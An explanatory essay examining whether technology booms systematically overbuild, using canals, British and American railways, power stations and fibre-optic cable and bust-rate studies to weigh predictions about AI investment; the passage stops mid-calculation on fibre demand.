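# Do human societies systematically overshoot in technological and economic growth, and does that predict the course of AI?

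## What it means to say that societies overshoot

Overshoot is growth that passes a limit or an efficient level and later has to reverse. In writing about technology, the word usually refers to the claim that human societies build, buy or use too much of whatever is new. Writers cite canals, railways and fibre-optic cable as evidence. In 2026, several writers extended the claim to artificial intelligence.

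The financial historian Liaquat Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, compares AI investment with the building of the American railways. Railway construction took about 2.5% of GDP on average through the 1870s and 1880s, and projected spending on AI infrastructure, at $800 billion to $1 trillion a year, comes to 2–3%. In 1873 the railway money ran short and the bank of Jay Cooke, then the country's most prominent banker, closed. Within two years, a third of American railway bonds had stopped paying interest. Ahamed fears the same sequence for AI, in which speculative investment surges, companies build too much, and prices inflate and then crash. In a September interview with Derek Thompson (2026), *The New Book That Scares Big Tech*, he called overbuilding inevitable so long as every company is trying to be first. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), which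 models how a technology spreads through a network of adopters, also warns that AI may repeat a historical pattern of "overshoot and collapse".

Yet Ahamed puts the setback to the network at only five years, after which the railways continued to drive American growth for half a century. *The year the bubble burst* (Edwards, 2026), a review of Ahamed's book, adds that most of the lines from that boom still exist and still serve a purpose. The United States plainly built too much railway from the standpoint of many bondholders, but it may well not have from the standpoint of the people who rode the trains and shipped freight on them over the following decades.

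### What can overshoot, and past what

The most general account of overshoot comes from environmental science. In *Limits to Growth*, Meadows, Randers and Meadows (2004) say that overshoot occurs when something grows, there is a limit it cannot safely pass, and people perceive the limit or respond to it too late. Their examples range from fishing fleets to condominiums. Builders use today's prices to decide whether to build condominiums that will reach the market in two or three years. Because many builders respond to the same prices, they build too many. This account fits almost anything, including a driver on an icy road, so saying that societies overshoot means almost nothing until someone specifies what grows and what level it passes.

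Four kinds of overshoot matter for technology and growth. Share prices overshoot when they rise above what a company's future profits can support. Physical capacity overshoots, or is "overbuilt", when firms build more than customers will buy at prices that cover its cost. The use of natural resources overshoots when people draw on forests, fish or the atmosphere faster than nature can renew them or absorb the waste. The use of a technology overshoots when it passes the socially efficient level, at which the last unit's benefit to everyone equals its cost to everyone. "Everyone" includes people who neither bought nor sold the technology, such as the neighbours of a busy road.

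A technology can overshoot by one of these standards and fall short by another. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2013) reports that the passenger forecast for Bangkok's Skytrain, a $2 billion urban railway, was 2.5 times the actual traffic. Capacity overshot demand, leaving platforms too long for the shortened trains and surplus carriages in the depot. But Flyvbjerg and his colleagues also think urban rail was probably a good idea for such a congested and polluted city. If each person who leaves a car at home spares everyone else some traffic and fumes, then ridership was probably below the socially efficient level even while carriages stood idle.

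All of these judgements depend on a standard of comparison, and that standard can change. Each year, the research organisation Global Footprint Network publishes the date, called Earth Overshoot Day, by which humanity has used up what the planet's ecosystems can regenerate in that year. The date moved from July 24 in 2025 to July 30 in 2026, so the measured overshoot shrank even though people were using more. Global Footprint Network's *How the Date of Earth Overshoot Day 2026 Was Calculated* (2026) explains that a higher scientific estimate of how much carbon the oceans absorb, together with smaller data revisions, moved the date eight days later, while real deterioration moved it two days earlier.

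The yardstick is even less reliable for shares, because it is a guess about the future. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) write the price of an asset as P = F + B. F is today's value of all the cash the asset will bring in, discounted for delay and risk, and B is the remainder, or bubble. The market shows only P, so F has to be estimated, and small differences in assumptions can change it a lot. Suppose a share will pay $10 next year, the payment will grow at a steady rate g for ever, and investors want a return of 8%. Then F = 10 / (0.08 − g), which gives $200 if g is 3% and $500 if g is 6%. Two careful analysts could therefore disagree about whether a price of $400 is double the right value or a bargain. Wang and Chen cite the economist Eugene Fama's point that anyone who tests whether a price is wrong is also testing their own model of what the price should be. They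 therefore want several kinds of evidence before they will call any part of the AI market a bubble.

### Foresight and hindsight

Even with an agreed measure, overshoot can be judged from two points in time. Investment can be too high given what people could know when they made it (excess in foresight), or it can prove too high once the outcome is known (excess in hindsight). This distinction is surprisingly hard to apply.

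*Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch's history of technology booms, begins with the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the leading American radio manufacturer and broadcaster of the 1920s. An RCA share cost $43 in January 1926, $568 at its peak in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Even with dividends included, the price did not regain its 1929 level until the 1960s, and by then the company earned most of its money from television. In hindsight, the 1929 price was clearly excessive, since anyone who bought at the peak lost 97% in three years.

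The price chart alone can't show whether there was excess in foresight. The buyers of 1929 may have been foolish, paying a price that no sensible view of radio's future could justify, or they may have made a reasonable bet on a promising company and lost. Goldfarb and Kirsch call any steep rise and then steep fall in price a "boom and bust", and keep the word "bubble" for those in which the buyers were foolish. Identifying a bubble therefore takes evidence about the buyers. Goldfarb and Kirsch look for a rush of newcomers who lacked the tools or experience to judge any price, or for a record of investors defending the price with especially bad arguments.

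A hypothetical example shows how investors can pay a reasonable price and still lose everything. If a new company has a one-in-five chance of being worth $1,000 a share and a four-in-five chance of being worth nothing, a fair price is $200 a share, ignoring any reward for bearing risk. Buyers at that price will lose everything four times in five without having made a mistake. A historian who studied only the failures would mistake every one for a mania.

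Hindsight can also make a low price look like a failure to see a technology's promise. In 1879 the early Bell telephone company tried to sell shares with a face value of $100 and could get only $50 for them. Within months, after a legal settlement with its rival Western Union, the last of those shares sold for $600 each. But as Goldfarb and Kirsch point out, investors had good reasons for doubt in 1879. The patents faced challenges, a much richer competitor was in the field, and a network on which any subscriber could call any other was barely a year old. The surviving sources are not enough to tell whether the people who paid $600 were buying in a bubble.

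The distinction matters for policy because a government might have reason to step in if investors are behaving foolishly, but if they are making sensible experiments, some of which fail, the losses are the cost of finding out what works. *Do Major Technology Advancements Lead to Overinvestment?* (Li, 2026), a note by an economist at the US Federal Reserve, describes an economy in which investors take the risk of overinvestment fully into account and still end up with too much capital. Li thinks AI investment might end that way, but that this is not necessarily a reason to curb it now.

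Ahamed argues that the line between visionary investment and ruinous excess "is invisible until after you ...". If excess can be recognized only in hindsight, that would seem to rule out a confident warning. But Ahamed also holds that competition makes overbuilding inevitable, and therefore foreseeable. Both claims can be true if one can know that a boom will go too far without knowing when, or by how much. However, a single railway boom, or even three famous ones, is not enough evidence that overbuilding is inevitable.

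### What "systematically" requires

New technologies are risky, so some investments in them will fail by chance. Saying that societies *systematically* overshoot means that the excess is greater than chance and hindsight together would produce, and that people overinvest more than they underinvest.

Transport forecasts provide one example of passing this test and one of failing it. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors compared forecast traffic with actual first-year traffic for 183 road projects and 27 railways in 14 countries. Half of the road forecasts missed by more than 20%, but the errors went in both directions, as they would under ordinary uncertainty. Traffic was more than 20% below forecast on 21% of the roads and more than 20% above it on 28%. With two unusual German projects left out, 84% of the railways fell more than 20% short of their forecasts, and none beat its forecast by that margin.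 On average the rail forecasts were about double the actual ridership, and chance is not a plausible explanation for errors this large and one-sided.

However large and frequent forecasting errors are, they are evidence of systematic overshoot only if the forecasts are mostly too high. Almost all earlier studies concluded that traffic forecasts run too high, but their samples were small. In a sample ten to twenty times larger, rail forecasts still tended to be too high, but road forecasts did not. Canals, railways and fibre-optic cable are only three cases, so they are weak evidence that societies overshoot in general.

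People also chose these three cases because of how they ended, and hindsight can bias that choice in two ways. First, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, observe that histories of bubbles mostly describe the ones that burst, though many industries whose shares soared kept rising. American health-care shares, for example, more than doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by over 65% a year for the next three years, but this episode is rarely cited. Second, Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, note that scholars study technologies they know changed the economy, whereas investors at the time could not know which ones would. They build on this a theory in which fully rational investors produce price patterns that look like bubbles. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, show that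 under the theory's standard settings the pattern disappears once firms can choose when to adopt the technology. That is a serious problem for the theory, but the warning about how scholars pick their cases does not depend on the theory.

Once someone has measured a systematic tendency to overshoot, planners can also foresee more of the excess. The first planners to overestimate rail traffic may have made an honest error. But a planner who knows that nine in ten rail forecasts are too high, and still takes the next one at face value, could have foreseen that they would probably build too much. If technology investment has the same bias, investors in AI have less excuse than the railway investors had.

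### Two predictions about AI

People who say that AI will overshoot usually have one of two things in mind, and often slide between them.

The *investment prediction* is that companies will put more money into AI than it earns back, and that a bust will follow. It would be wrong if the data centres, over their working lives, earned enough to cover their cost and a normal return on capital, or if spending and share prices never fell sharply. The prediction needs a date and a size, because without them it could never be proved wrong. Greenwood and his co-authors, for instance, count a crash only if prices fall by 40% or more within two years after they flag a run-up. They chose the short window so that someone who warned of a bubble in 1996 could not claim to have been right in 2000. The prediction could also come half true. A panic could cut off projects that would have been profitable, or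 rich companies could absorb poor returns for years without a bust.

At the end of November 2026, the evidence on earnings was mixed. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres in service. So far, AI companies have not built ahead of paying customers, unlike the companies in the busts they studied. However, revenue would have to grow by 64% a year to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years, and it is not yet clear whether it will.

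The *use prediction* is that people, firms and governments will adopt AI more widely, or sooner, than is good for society. Investors' returns can't show whether this is true, and it is much harder to agree on what is good for society than on what investors earned. The prediction would be wrong if the last uses added still did more good than harm, including harm to outsiders, and if waiting would have done more harm than good. Places that adopted AI late could provide evidence. If they avoided no serious harm by waiting, the early adopters did not go too fast.

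Neither prediction implies the other. AI could ruin its investors and still serve the public well, as many of the railways did. It could also earn its investors large returns while harming other people. Neither a crash in AI shares nor high profits in the industry would therefore be evidence about whether society was using too much AI.

Both predictions rely on the past, and the usual way to do this systematically is to use a base rate, the share of past cases that had a given outcome. The set of past cases is the reference class. Warren and Gildea's reference class is technology booms that needed a large physical build-out, and three in four of those ended in a bust. Greenwood and his co-authors use American industries whose shares had soared, and the crash rate depends on the size of the rise used to define the class. The chance of a crash was 20% for industries that had beaten the market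 by 50% over two years, 53% at 100%, and 80% at 150%. Because the forecast for the same industry changes with the reference class, the choice of class needs its own argument. For the use prediction, nobody can compute a base rate until they have decided how much use was too much for each past technology.

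## How often technology booms have ended in busts

Three research projects have counted technology booms and busts beyond the famous cases. Two of them produced similar figures, 73% and 75%, but these are percentages of different things, and the similarity is mostly a coincidence.

### The three counts

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) examined 51 major innovations that companies brought to market between 1825 and 2000. It tested the share prices of the companies that commercialized each innovation for a rapid rise followed by a decline, and found this pattern in 73% of cases. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*, an article from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, cites the result as 37 of 51 innovations to support the view that investment bubbles in technology are more common than not.

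Sorescu and colleagues call all of these episodes bubbles, but prices can rise and fall without buyers having paid more than the evidence justified. Their 73% figure measures how often a boom and bust occurred, not how often investors were ruined. The parent firms' shares beat the market from the start of the bubble to its end, so someone who bought before the boom and held through the bust did well. Altimetry, an investment-research firm, puts the average margin at 45 percentage points, though its account credits the study to the wrong people and deserves some caution. Many investors probably did worse, because the firms sold new shares during the bubbles, and sold more of them in bigger bubbles, so a good deal of the money went in at high prices.

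In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch study technologies that did not set off a speculative bubble as well as those that did. They compare the usual approach of studying only manias to studying the diets of racehorses that won the Triple Crown. Even if most winners ate more oats than vegetables, that would not show that oats make horses fast, because the losers may have eaten oats too. To avoid this problem, Goldfarb and Kirsch took their cases from research on long waves, which are decades-long swings in economic growth that some economists link to new technologies. The researchers who compiled those lists of innovations had chosen them for their economic importance, regardless of how related shares had performed.

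Goldfarb and Kirsch developed their explanation of bubbles from 58 innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970. They then tested it, unchanged, on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet, personal computers and laparoscopic surgery. This is why their book is described as a study of either 58 or 88 technologies.

Goldfarb and Kirsch find in their book that some major innovations came with bubbles and others did not, but they give no percentage. They find a boom and bust in radio and milder ones in television and the telephone, but none in polyester or the laser. They find no speculation at all in insulin, despite what it did for sick children. An appendix lists the 58 innovations with details of each, so a reader could try to work out a rate. That rate would not be comparable with the 73%, because Goldfarb and Kirsch count a bubble only where there is evidence that the buyers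 were foolish, which is a much stricter test than a rise and a fall.

In the newest and largest count, William Gildea examined nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found some 200 booms that needed a large physical build-out. Three in four of those ended in a bust, including the booms in British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. If prices fell less than that in all the booms that did not bust, only about three in eight of all the booms led to a fall of 58% or more.

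Warren and Gildea published these figures on November 30, 2026 in Exponential View, a newsletter on technology and the economy. The longer study, *Borrowed Time*, appeared in a separate publication for professionals who follow the AI economy. The newsletter's summary contains the totals and a couple of examples, but it does not list the 200 booms or give the thresholds for how far prices or investment had to rise to count as a boom, or fall to count as a bust. Readers of the summary therefore cannot tell how many borderline cases were included in the 75%, or whether a slightly stricter rule would have lowered it to 50%. The count of 51 innovations is much smaller, but Sorescu and colleagues have released their replication files, so other researchers can rerun it.

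### One history, several percentages

Suppose historians have good records of 300 technologies. For 150 of them, investors could buy shares in companies that depended on the technology. Share prices boomed in 80 of those cases, and 60 of those booms ended in a bust. A popular author writes a book about the ten most spectacular busts.

| Cases counted | Number of cases | Busts among them | Bust rate |
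|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Technologies with traded shares | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| Booms | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| The ten in the popular book | 10 | 10 | 100% |

These numbers are invented, but Gildea's real ones follow much the same pattern. Three-quarters of 200 booms is 150 busts, or about 19% of nearly 800 technologies, leaving aside any busts in technologies that needed no build-out. The 73% that Sorescu and colleagues report is also a share of technologies, not of booms. As shares of technologies, the two counts that seemed to agree are 73% and 19%.

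Most of that gap probably comes from how the samples were chosen. All 51 innovations were major, and each had a parent firm with a publicly available share price. A list of 800 technologies must include many lesser ones, and probably many that no listed company depended on. The two studies may also differ in how large a fall they count as a bust.

Which percentage to use depends on the question. The claim that societies always overdo new technologies covers all technologies, and by Gildea's figures most of them never had a build-out boom. When a boom is already under way, as with AI, the 19% is not relevant, and the figure to start from is the share of booms that ended in busts.

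### Shares to speculate in

A speculative bubble can't form around a technology if investors have no way to buy into it. Goldfarb and Kirsch show how much this matters with the arc lamp, which makes light by passing a current across the gap between two carbon rods. In April 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve arc lamps, and newspapers covered it widely. Local businessmen who knew Brush funded his company. Perhaps forty dubious promoters tried to raise money for lighting ventures in the city, apparently without much success. Cleveland had no stock exchange until 1900, and before then its newspapers quoted share prices for only two companies connected with Brush.

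The same lamps set off a bubble in London. The British company that held Brush's rights spun off a series of "little Brushes", each with its own territory. The electrical companies that registered in Britain between January and May 1882 could together issue up to £9 million of shares. In mid-May the main company lost £600,000 of its market value in three days. The London Stock Exchange listed small companies that New York turned away. It also settled trades only once a fortnight, while New York settled the next day, so people in London could buy shares they had no money to pay for.

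Arc lighting had a bubble in London but not in Cleveland, so a single yes-or-no entry for the technology would be misleading. The case also suggests that old technologies with no boom are a poor guide to the present, because many of them had no boom only because ordinary people had no way to invest. Early telephone shares were just as hard to buy. In 1879, twelve people owned more than half the stock of the national Bell company. Counting such cases lowers the historical rate for a reason that no longer applies to most new technologies, and certainly not to AI.

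### How far is a fall?

Telephone shares later traded more freely, but their price history is hard to fit to a clear rule. Goldfarb and Kirsch reconstructed the prices from Boston newspapers. A share of American Bell cost $145 in October 1881 and $296 in March 1883. By the summer of 1884 it had fallen to $150, perhaps because rivals were still fighting Bell's patents in court. After the Supreme Court upheld the patents in 1887, the price recovered and stayed around $200–$230 until late 1889.

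The telephone stock's price had risen 104% from $145 and then fallen 49% to $150. This was a crash if a crash is a fall of 40%, but not if the price has to fall by half, which it missed by two dollars, or lose everything it gained. Goldfarb and Kirsch ask whether to call it a bubble and note that the stock was volatile. They expect bigger swings from a company doing something new than from a stable utility, so they want a more extreme fall before they suspect that anything is wrong. This makes sense, but it also means that the same 49% fall could count as a bust in one industry and as ordinary volatility in another.

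How a study defines a boom matters as much as how it defines a bust. In *Equity Industry/Sector Price Run-ups and Future Returns*, LeCompte describes the definition that Greenwood, Shleifer and You use in the study that found a 53% crash rate. An industry's shares must have more than doubled in two years and beaten the market by over 100%, and they must be up at least 50% over five years. The five-year condition excludes industries that are only recovering from a collapse. Investors can apply this definition at the time because it uses only past returns.

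Measuring from the peak is different, because the peak can be identified only after prices have fallen. For example, a share might rise from $100 to $200, when an observer calls it a boom, and then to $400 before falling by Gildea's median of 58%, to $168. Someone who bought at the peak would be down 58%, someone who bought when the observer called the boom would be down 16%, and someone who bought at $100 would be up 68%. Falls from the peak can therefore be common even if early buyers have only modest losses, which fits Sorescu and colleagues' findings on returns over the whole bubble.

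### Can a statistical test do better?

Formal statistical tests are an alternative to these rules of thumb, and Alina Sorescu presents them as an advance on earlier work that judged price swings in hindsight. But the tests have problems of their own, which a recent paper shows can be severe with new technologies.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, examine a popular test known as PSY, which economists use to look for bubbles as they form. It treats a random walk, in which each price change is unpredictable, as normal, and raises an alarm when prices accelerate. Chen and colleagues built a simulated stock market with a new technology and no bubble. Growth in (log) dividends each year is

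Δd = c + δ + ε,

where c is the ordinary growth rate, ε is random noise and δ is the boost from the technology, which builds up to a peak and then fades as adoption finishes. Investors in the model value shares correctly. The price they pay includes a term for all the boosts still to come, with each year's boost multiplied by about 0.97 for every year of waiting. As the best years get closer, investors discount them less, so this term grows faster and faster. The acceleration looks just like speculation.

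A test at the usual 5% level should raise a false alarm in 5% of samples. In this market, Chen and colleagues got false alarms in 93% of samples when they applied the test to prices with the trend removed, and in 100% when they applied it to the ratio of prices to dividends. Once they removed the effect of the technology, the rate fell to about 5%.

This is a serious problem for counts that identify bubbles by acceleration alone, but less so for counts that also require a fall. In the model, investors expect the same return every year, and the technology speeds up price growth without making prices drop, so a test that requires a steep decline would be less likely to mistake this growth for a bubble. Whether the 73% figure has the same problem depends on which test Sorescu and colleagues used and how it treated the decline.

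In real market data, some bubbles remain after the correction. For the Nasdaq, the American exchange on which many technology companies trade, the ordinary test flags May 1996 and November 1999 to March 2000. When Chen and colleagues adjust for productivity, investment in information technology and patents, the 1996 signal disappears, but the months from December 1999 to March 2000 still look explosive. After the adjustment, they find no remaining sign of a bubble in the AI rally of 2020–2025. They caution that this doesn't prove there was no speculation, because a boom can itself raise investment and patents, which hides part of a bubble from the adjusted test.

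### Forgotten failures and famous manias

The lists of 51 and 58 innovations both include only technologies that turned out to matter, and researchers still had to decide how much a technology must matter to be included. *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the first study, used just 16 "epochal" innovations from the United States and Britain. The later version included "major" innovations, which raised the number to 51.

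Overlooking failed technologies can make busts look too common among technologies and too rare among booms. Suppose historians had left 200 failures out of the earlier invented history of 300 technologies, and that 20 of these had a boom and a bust while the other 180 never interested investors. Including them lowers the share of technologies that had a bust from 20% to 16% (80 of 500), but raises the share of booms that ended in one from 75% to 80% (80 of 100). The size of these errors in real life is hard to estimate because the evidence on forgotten technologies is, by definition, missing.

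A list of technologies drawn up from memory will also have too many bubbles on it, because it will favor well-known technologies. According to INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), the publisher's press release for the Sorescu study, better-known innovations were more likely to have a bubble. The money that companies raised during a bubble was also associated with greater public awareness of the innovation later, even after the bubble had burst, so bubbles may help to make technologies well known.

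Ahamed compares AI with the American railway boom, the boom of the 1920s in cars, electricity and housing, and the fibre-optic boom of 1995–2000, when IT investment rose from 3% of GDP to nearly 5%. Ahamed chose these cases as large private investment booms, which is a reasonable way to look for precedents for AI. Cases like these are good evidence about how a bust unfolds, but not about how often booms end in one. To estimate that, someone would have to set a minimum size first and then include every boom that reached it, whether or not it ended in a bust.

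The financial economist William Goetzmann studied booms in 42 national stock markets from 1900 to 2014, according to PBS's summary of his paper *Bubble Investing*. He identified every time prices had at least doubled within three years and found that crashes wiped out the gains in only 10% of cases. Goetzmann warns against drawing conclusions from the famous bubbles.

However, that 10% is too low an estimate for technology booms. A national market includes banks, breweries and other businesses unrelated to the new technology, so it swings less than a single industry does. Goetzmann's test for a crash is also stricter than a 40% fall, because a price that has doubled must fall by 50% to lose its gains. The result is stronger evidence against the general idea that booms must end in crashes than it is about AI.

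### Fewer cases than there seem to be

A sample of 51 innovations is weaker evidence than 51 independent cases would be, because share prices in different industries often rise and fall together. In *Kindleberger Cycles*, Morck (2021) describes the manias, panics and crashes that sweep through stock markets at irregular intervals, and names them after the economic historian Charles Kindleberger. Money can pour into "hot" new technologies during these cycles. Radio shares soared in the late 1920s, as did interest in aviation, and 127 airline and aircraft companies sold shares to the public after Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic. Counting radio and aviation as two busts therefore partly counts the crash of 1929 twice. Internet and telecommunications companies also collapsed together after 2000.

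Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If n cases fall into groups with an average of m cases each, and r measures how closely outcomes within a group go together (0 for not at all, 1 for perfectly), then the sample carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent cases. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the 51 innovations came in groups of five and that r was 0.5. Then they would be worth 51 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 17 independent cases. With 51 independent cases, the margin of error around 73% runs from about 61% to 85%. With 17, it runs from about 52% to 94%. The best estimate is still 73%, but one can no longer be sure that busts are much more common than a coin toss would make them. These margins allow only for chance, so any bias in how the innovations were chosen comes on top.

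The grouping may be looser than that. Altimetry describes most of the bubbles in the study as small and limited to the few companies selling the new product, and reports that some arose during the Great Depression and the inflation of the 1970s, when the wider market was doing badly. If so, r is low and the 51 innovations count as nearly 51 independent cases. The dates of the bubbles would show whether they are spread evenly over the two centuries, which would make the narrower range about right, or bunched around 1929 and 2000, which would favor the wider one.

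## How much past booms overbuilt

To judge how much a boom overbuilt, we have to look at what people built and who came to use it, because a count of busts doesn't show whether investors built a tenth too much or ten times too much. Five booms are worth measuring this way: American canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, American railroads before 1873, American power stations in the 1970s, and fibre-optic cable from 1996 to 2002. The evidence is best for British railways and fibre, largely because Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, has compared forecasts with results for both.

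### Copies of the Erie Canal

New York State paid for the Erie Canal, which fully opened in 1825. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, a book-length study of the British railway boom, notes that the canal was extremely profitable and admired even in Britain. Pennsylvania, Ohio, Indiana and other states expected similar success from their own canals and borrowed heavily to build them. The total length of American canals grew from about 1,300 miles in 1830 to about 3,300 in 1840.

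The Erie Canal was a poor guide to how other canals would do because it had the easiest route through the Appalachian Mountains and linked the Great Lakes to the port of New York. Few other canals could draw on so much trade. Construction stopped on many canals after the financial panic of 1837. In the early 1840s eight states and the Territory of Florida defaulted on their debts, though they had not borrowed all of the money for canals. Indiana had planned a Central Canal nearly 300 miles long and finished about eight miles of it.

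On many canal routes, demand never caught up with capacity. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) uses canals as its example of a technology that the next wave of innovation, railroads, made redundant. In 1857 Pennsylvania sold its main canal and rail route to the Pennsylvania Railroad for $7.5 million, less than the route had cost to build.

### Counting coaches

British railway promoters needed an Act of Parliament to force landowners to sell, so the Acts are a good record of what investors planned. Parliament authorized 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Railway spending peaked later, in 1847, at £44 million, or 7.3% of GDP, more than twice what Britain spent on its military. By the end of 1850, companies had opened only about half of the 8,000 miles that Parliament authorized from 1844 to 1846. They completed a small part of the rest over the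 next few years and abandoned the remainder, though later promoters revived some of those lines.

To show Parliament that a line would have customers, promoters hired "traffic takers", who posted observers on the existing roads day and night, usually for two weeks. They allowed ten passengers for each four-horse coach and eight for each two-horse coach, then doubled the total because they expected a railway to tempt more people to travel. If 20 four-horse and 10 two-horse coaches passed each day, the forecast would be (20 × 10 + 10 × 8) × 2 = 560 passengers a day. For freight, they generally counted only goods already travelling some distance in the railway's direction, and assumed no growth.

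The method was open to abuse. Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* quotes a story about a traffic taker who counted the sheep in a Wiltshire town on the day of its fair. He assumed the same number would come every day of the year, doubled or trebled it for "development", and calculated that sheep alone would earn the railway 15%.

The traffic takers' revenue forecasts from the 1830s turned out to be almost exactly right. Odlyzko puts this down to luck, because their errors cancelled out. Far more people took the train than predicted, but they made shorter journeys and paid somewhat less per mile. Railway supporters cited passenger numbers and left out revenue. One showed that 13 established lines carried 230% of the passengers forecast. By 1845 even critics of the boom believed that traffic had exceeded all expectations, and investors treated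 new forecasts as a safe minimum. The traffic takers were promising profits of about 7% a year, while many investors were hoping for 10%.

Forecasts of British railway revenue in the 1840s were much too high. For the lines authorized in 1845, forecast annual revenue was 11.4% of construction cost. At that rate, and at the planned cost of £20,000 a mile, the 4,000 miles that companies opened would have brought in £9.1 million a year. Odlyzko's most generous estimate for 1850 is £6 million, 34% less. He thinks revenue would probably have fallen more than 50% short if companies had built all 8,000 planned miles.

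He believes the main mistake was to ignore competition. Forecasters assumed that each line would have its traffic to itself. The York and North Midland Railway opened a branch to Harrogate that was expected to bring in £20,000 a year. The branch cost four times the original estimate and brought in £10,557, because two other lines now ran to the same town. When shareholders investigated the company, they found that the lines authorized before 1845 earned 7.65% after interest, those authorized in 1845 earned 4.15%, and those authorized in 1846 earned 0.07%.

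Across the whole railway industry, annual revenue per mile fell from £2,499 in 1845 to £1,833 in 1848 and did not pass its 1845 level until 1856. By then the network was 3.6 times as long as in 1845. On this measure, demand took about a decade to catch up with the added track.

Odlyzko argues that investors could have foreseen that railway revenue would fall short. By late 1846 they knew that total investment in railways would reach at least £200 million by about 1850. A 10% return on that sum would be £20 million a year, which would require £30 million in annual revenue if running costs took a third of it. Revenue was £6 million in 1845, so it had to grow fivefold in five years. It only doubled, and by 1860 it had still reached only £26 million.

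This excess looks clearly foreseeable, but investors had some reason to distrust the pessimists. An earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, had also looked like a disaster for a time. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes a group of major lines, excluding the three with the best routes, that had absorbed £18.0 million by January 1840, when the stock market valued them at only £14.9 million. But average dividends on established railways reached 4.3% in early 1843 and 7.3% in July 1847, while government bonds yielded about 3%. Low share prices on unfinished railways had been a false alarm in 1840, so investors in 1848 could reasonably wonder whether they were again.

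### Railroads ahead of the settlers

The American railroad network doubled from 35,000 miles in 1865 to 70,000 in 1872. Ahamed puts peak spending in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, or nearly 5% of GDP. Companies built competing lines along the same routes, and much of the new track ran through thinly populated parts of states such as Michigan and Wisconsin. By autumn 1872, barely 100 of the 350 railroads were paying dividends.

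In settled areas, American promoters estimated demand from existing traffic, much as the British did. The frontier had little traffic to count. Odlyzko explains that governments often gave railroads land there, which the companies expected to sell to farmers who would then ship their crops by train. Farmers did eventually settle much of the West, so the forecast was more wrong about when traffic would arrive than about how much there would be. The timing error was still serious because railroads had raised more than three-quarters of their money by selling bonds, and bondholders wanted their interest straight away.

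The best-known failure was the Northern Pacific, a railroad planned to run from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. Jay Cooke had committed to raising $100 million for it. By the start of 1873 he had raised $14 million, and workers had laid less than a third of the track.

Whether a railroad defaults depends on how much it borrowed as well as how much traffic it carries, so the default of a third of the country's railroad bonds does not mean that a third of the track was useless. Investors were funding another railroad boom by 1881, which suggests that if they had thought the country had too many lines, they soon changed their minds.

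### Seven per cent a year

American electricity companies made a simpler mistake: they assumed that demand would keep growing at its past rate. From the late 1940s to 1973, electricity use grew by about 7% a year, doubling every decade. A large power station took around ten years to plan and build, so in the early 1970s utilities were ordering plants for the demand they expected in the early 1980s.

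Growth then slowed sharply after the oil crisis of 1973, as electricity prices rose and the economy weakened. By 1983 the country was using only about a quarter more electricity than in 1973, growth of about 2.3% a year. A power system built for the old trend of 7% a year would have been 1.07¹⁰ / 1.023¹⁰ ≈ 1.57 times the size it needed to be. This fairly ordinary forecasting error was very expensive because plants took so long to build. If they had taken two years, the same error in the growth rate would have made the system only 9% too large.

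Utilities avoided much of the excess by cancelling plants. They had ordered about 250 nuclear reactors and cancelled nearly half of them, including every one ordered from 1974 to the end of the decade. Demand was growing slowly, reactors had become much more expensive, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to stricter regulation. Some cancellations came after builders had spent billions. In 1983 the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities, defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two reactors it had abandoned. Utilities had expected American electricity use to double in the ten years after 1973, but it took about 27.

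### A hundred days

By early 2002, dozens of companies had laid nearly 40 million miles of fibre-optic cable in the United States, according to Deseret News' *Is glut killing fiber optic firms*. That figure must count each strand in a cable separately. In an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Gerena quotes a consultant who saw companies in Washington, D.C. laying fibre next to cable others had laid the month before. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on digging up the streets.

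The claim behind this boom was that internet traffic doubled every hundred days, or grew more than 1,000% a year. Dreazen, in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a Wall Street Journal article from September 2002, traces the claim to UUNet, an internet carrier owned by the telephone company WorldCom. The US Commerce Department repeated it in 1998. People familiar with UUNet told Dreazen that the company routinely counted the capacity of its cables as traffic. WorldCom admitted that traffic had rarely, if ever, grown that fast, but denied meaning to mislead anyone.

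The claim that traffic was doubling every hundred days had once been roughly true. Odlyzko estimates that traffic on the main American internet networks rose from 16 terabytes a month in December 1994 to about 1,500 two years later, nearly a hundredfold, as web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought in the general public. After that, traffic roughly doubled each year. At that rate it grew 16-fold over the four years to the end of 2001, while doubling every hundred days would have produced growth of about 25,000-fold.

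Forecasters also applied the internet's growth rate to the whole long-distance network. At the end of 1997, the internet used only 10% of that network's bandwidth and was growing by 100% a year. Private data lines used 45% and were growing by 40%, and telephone calls used 45% and were growing by 10%. If total demand in 1997 was 100, then four more years at those rates would bring it to

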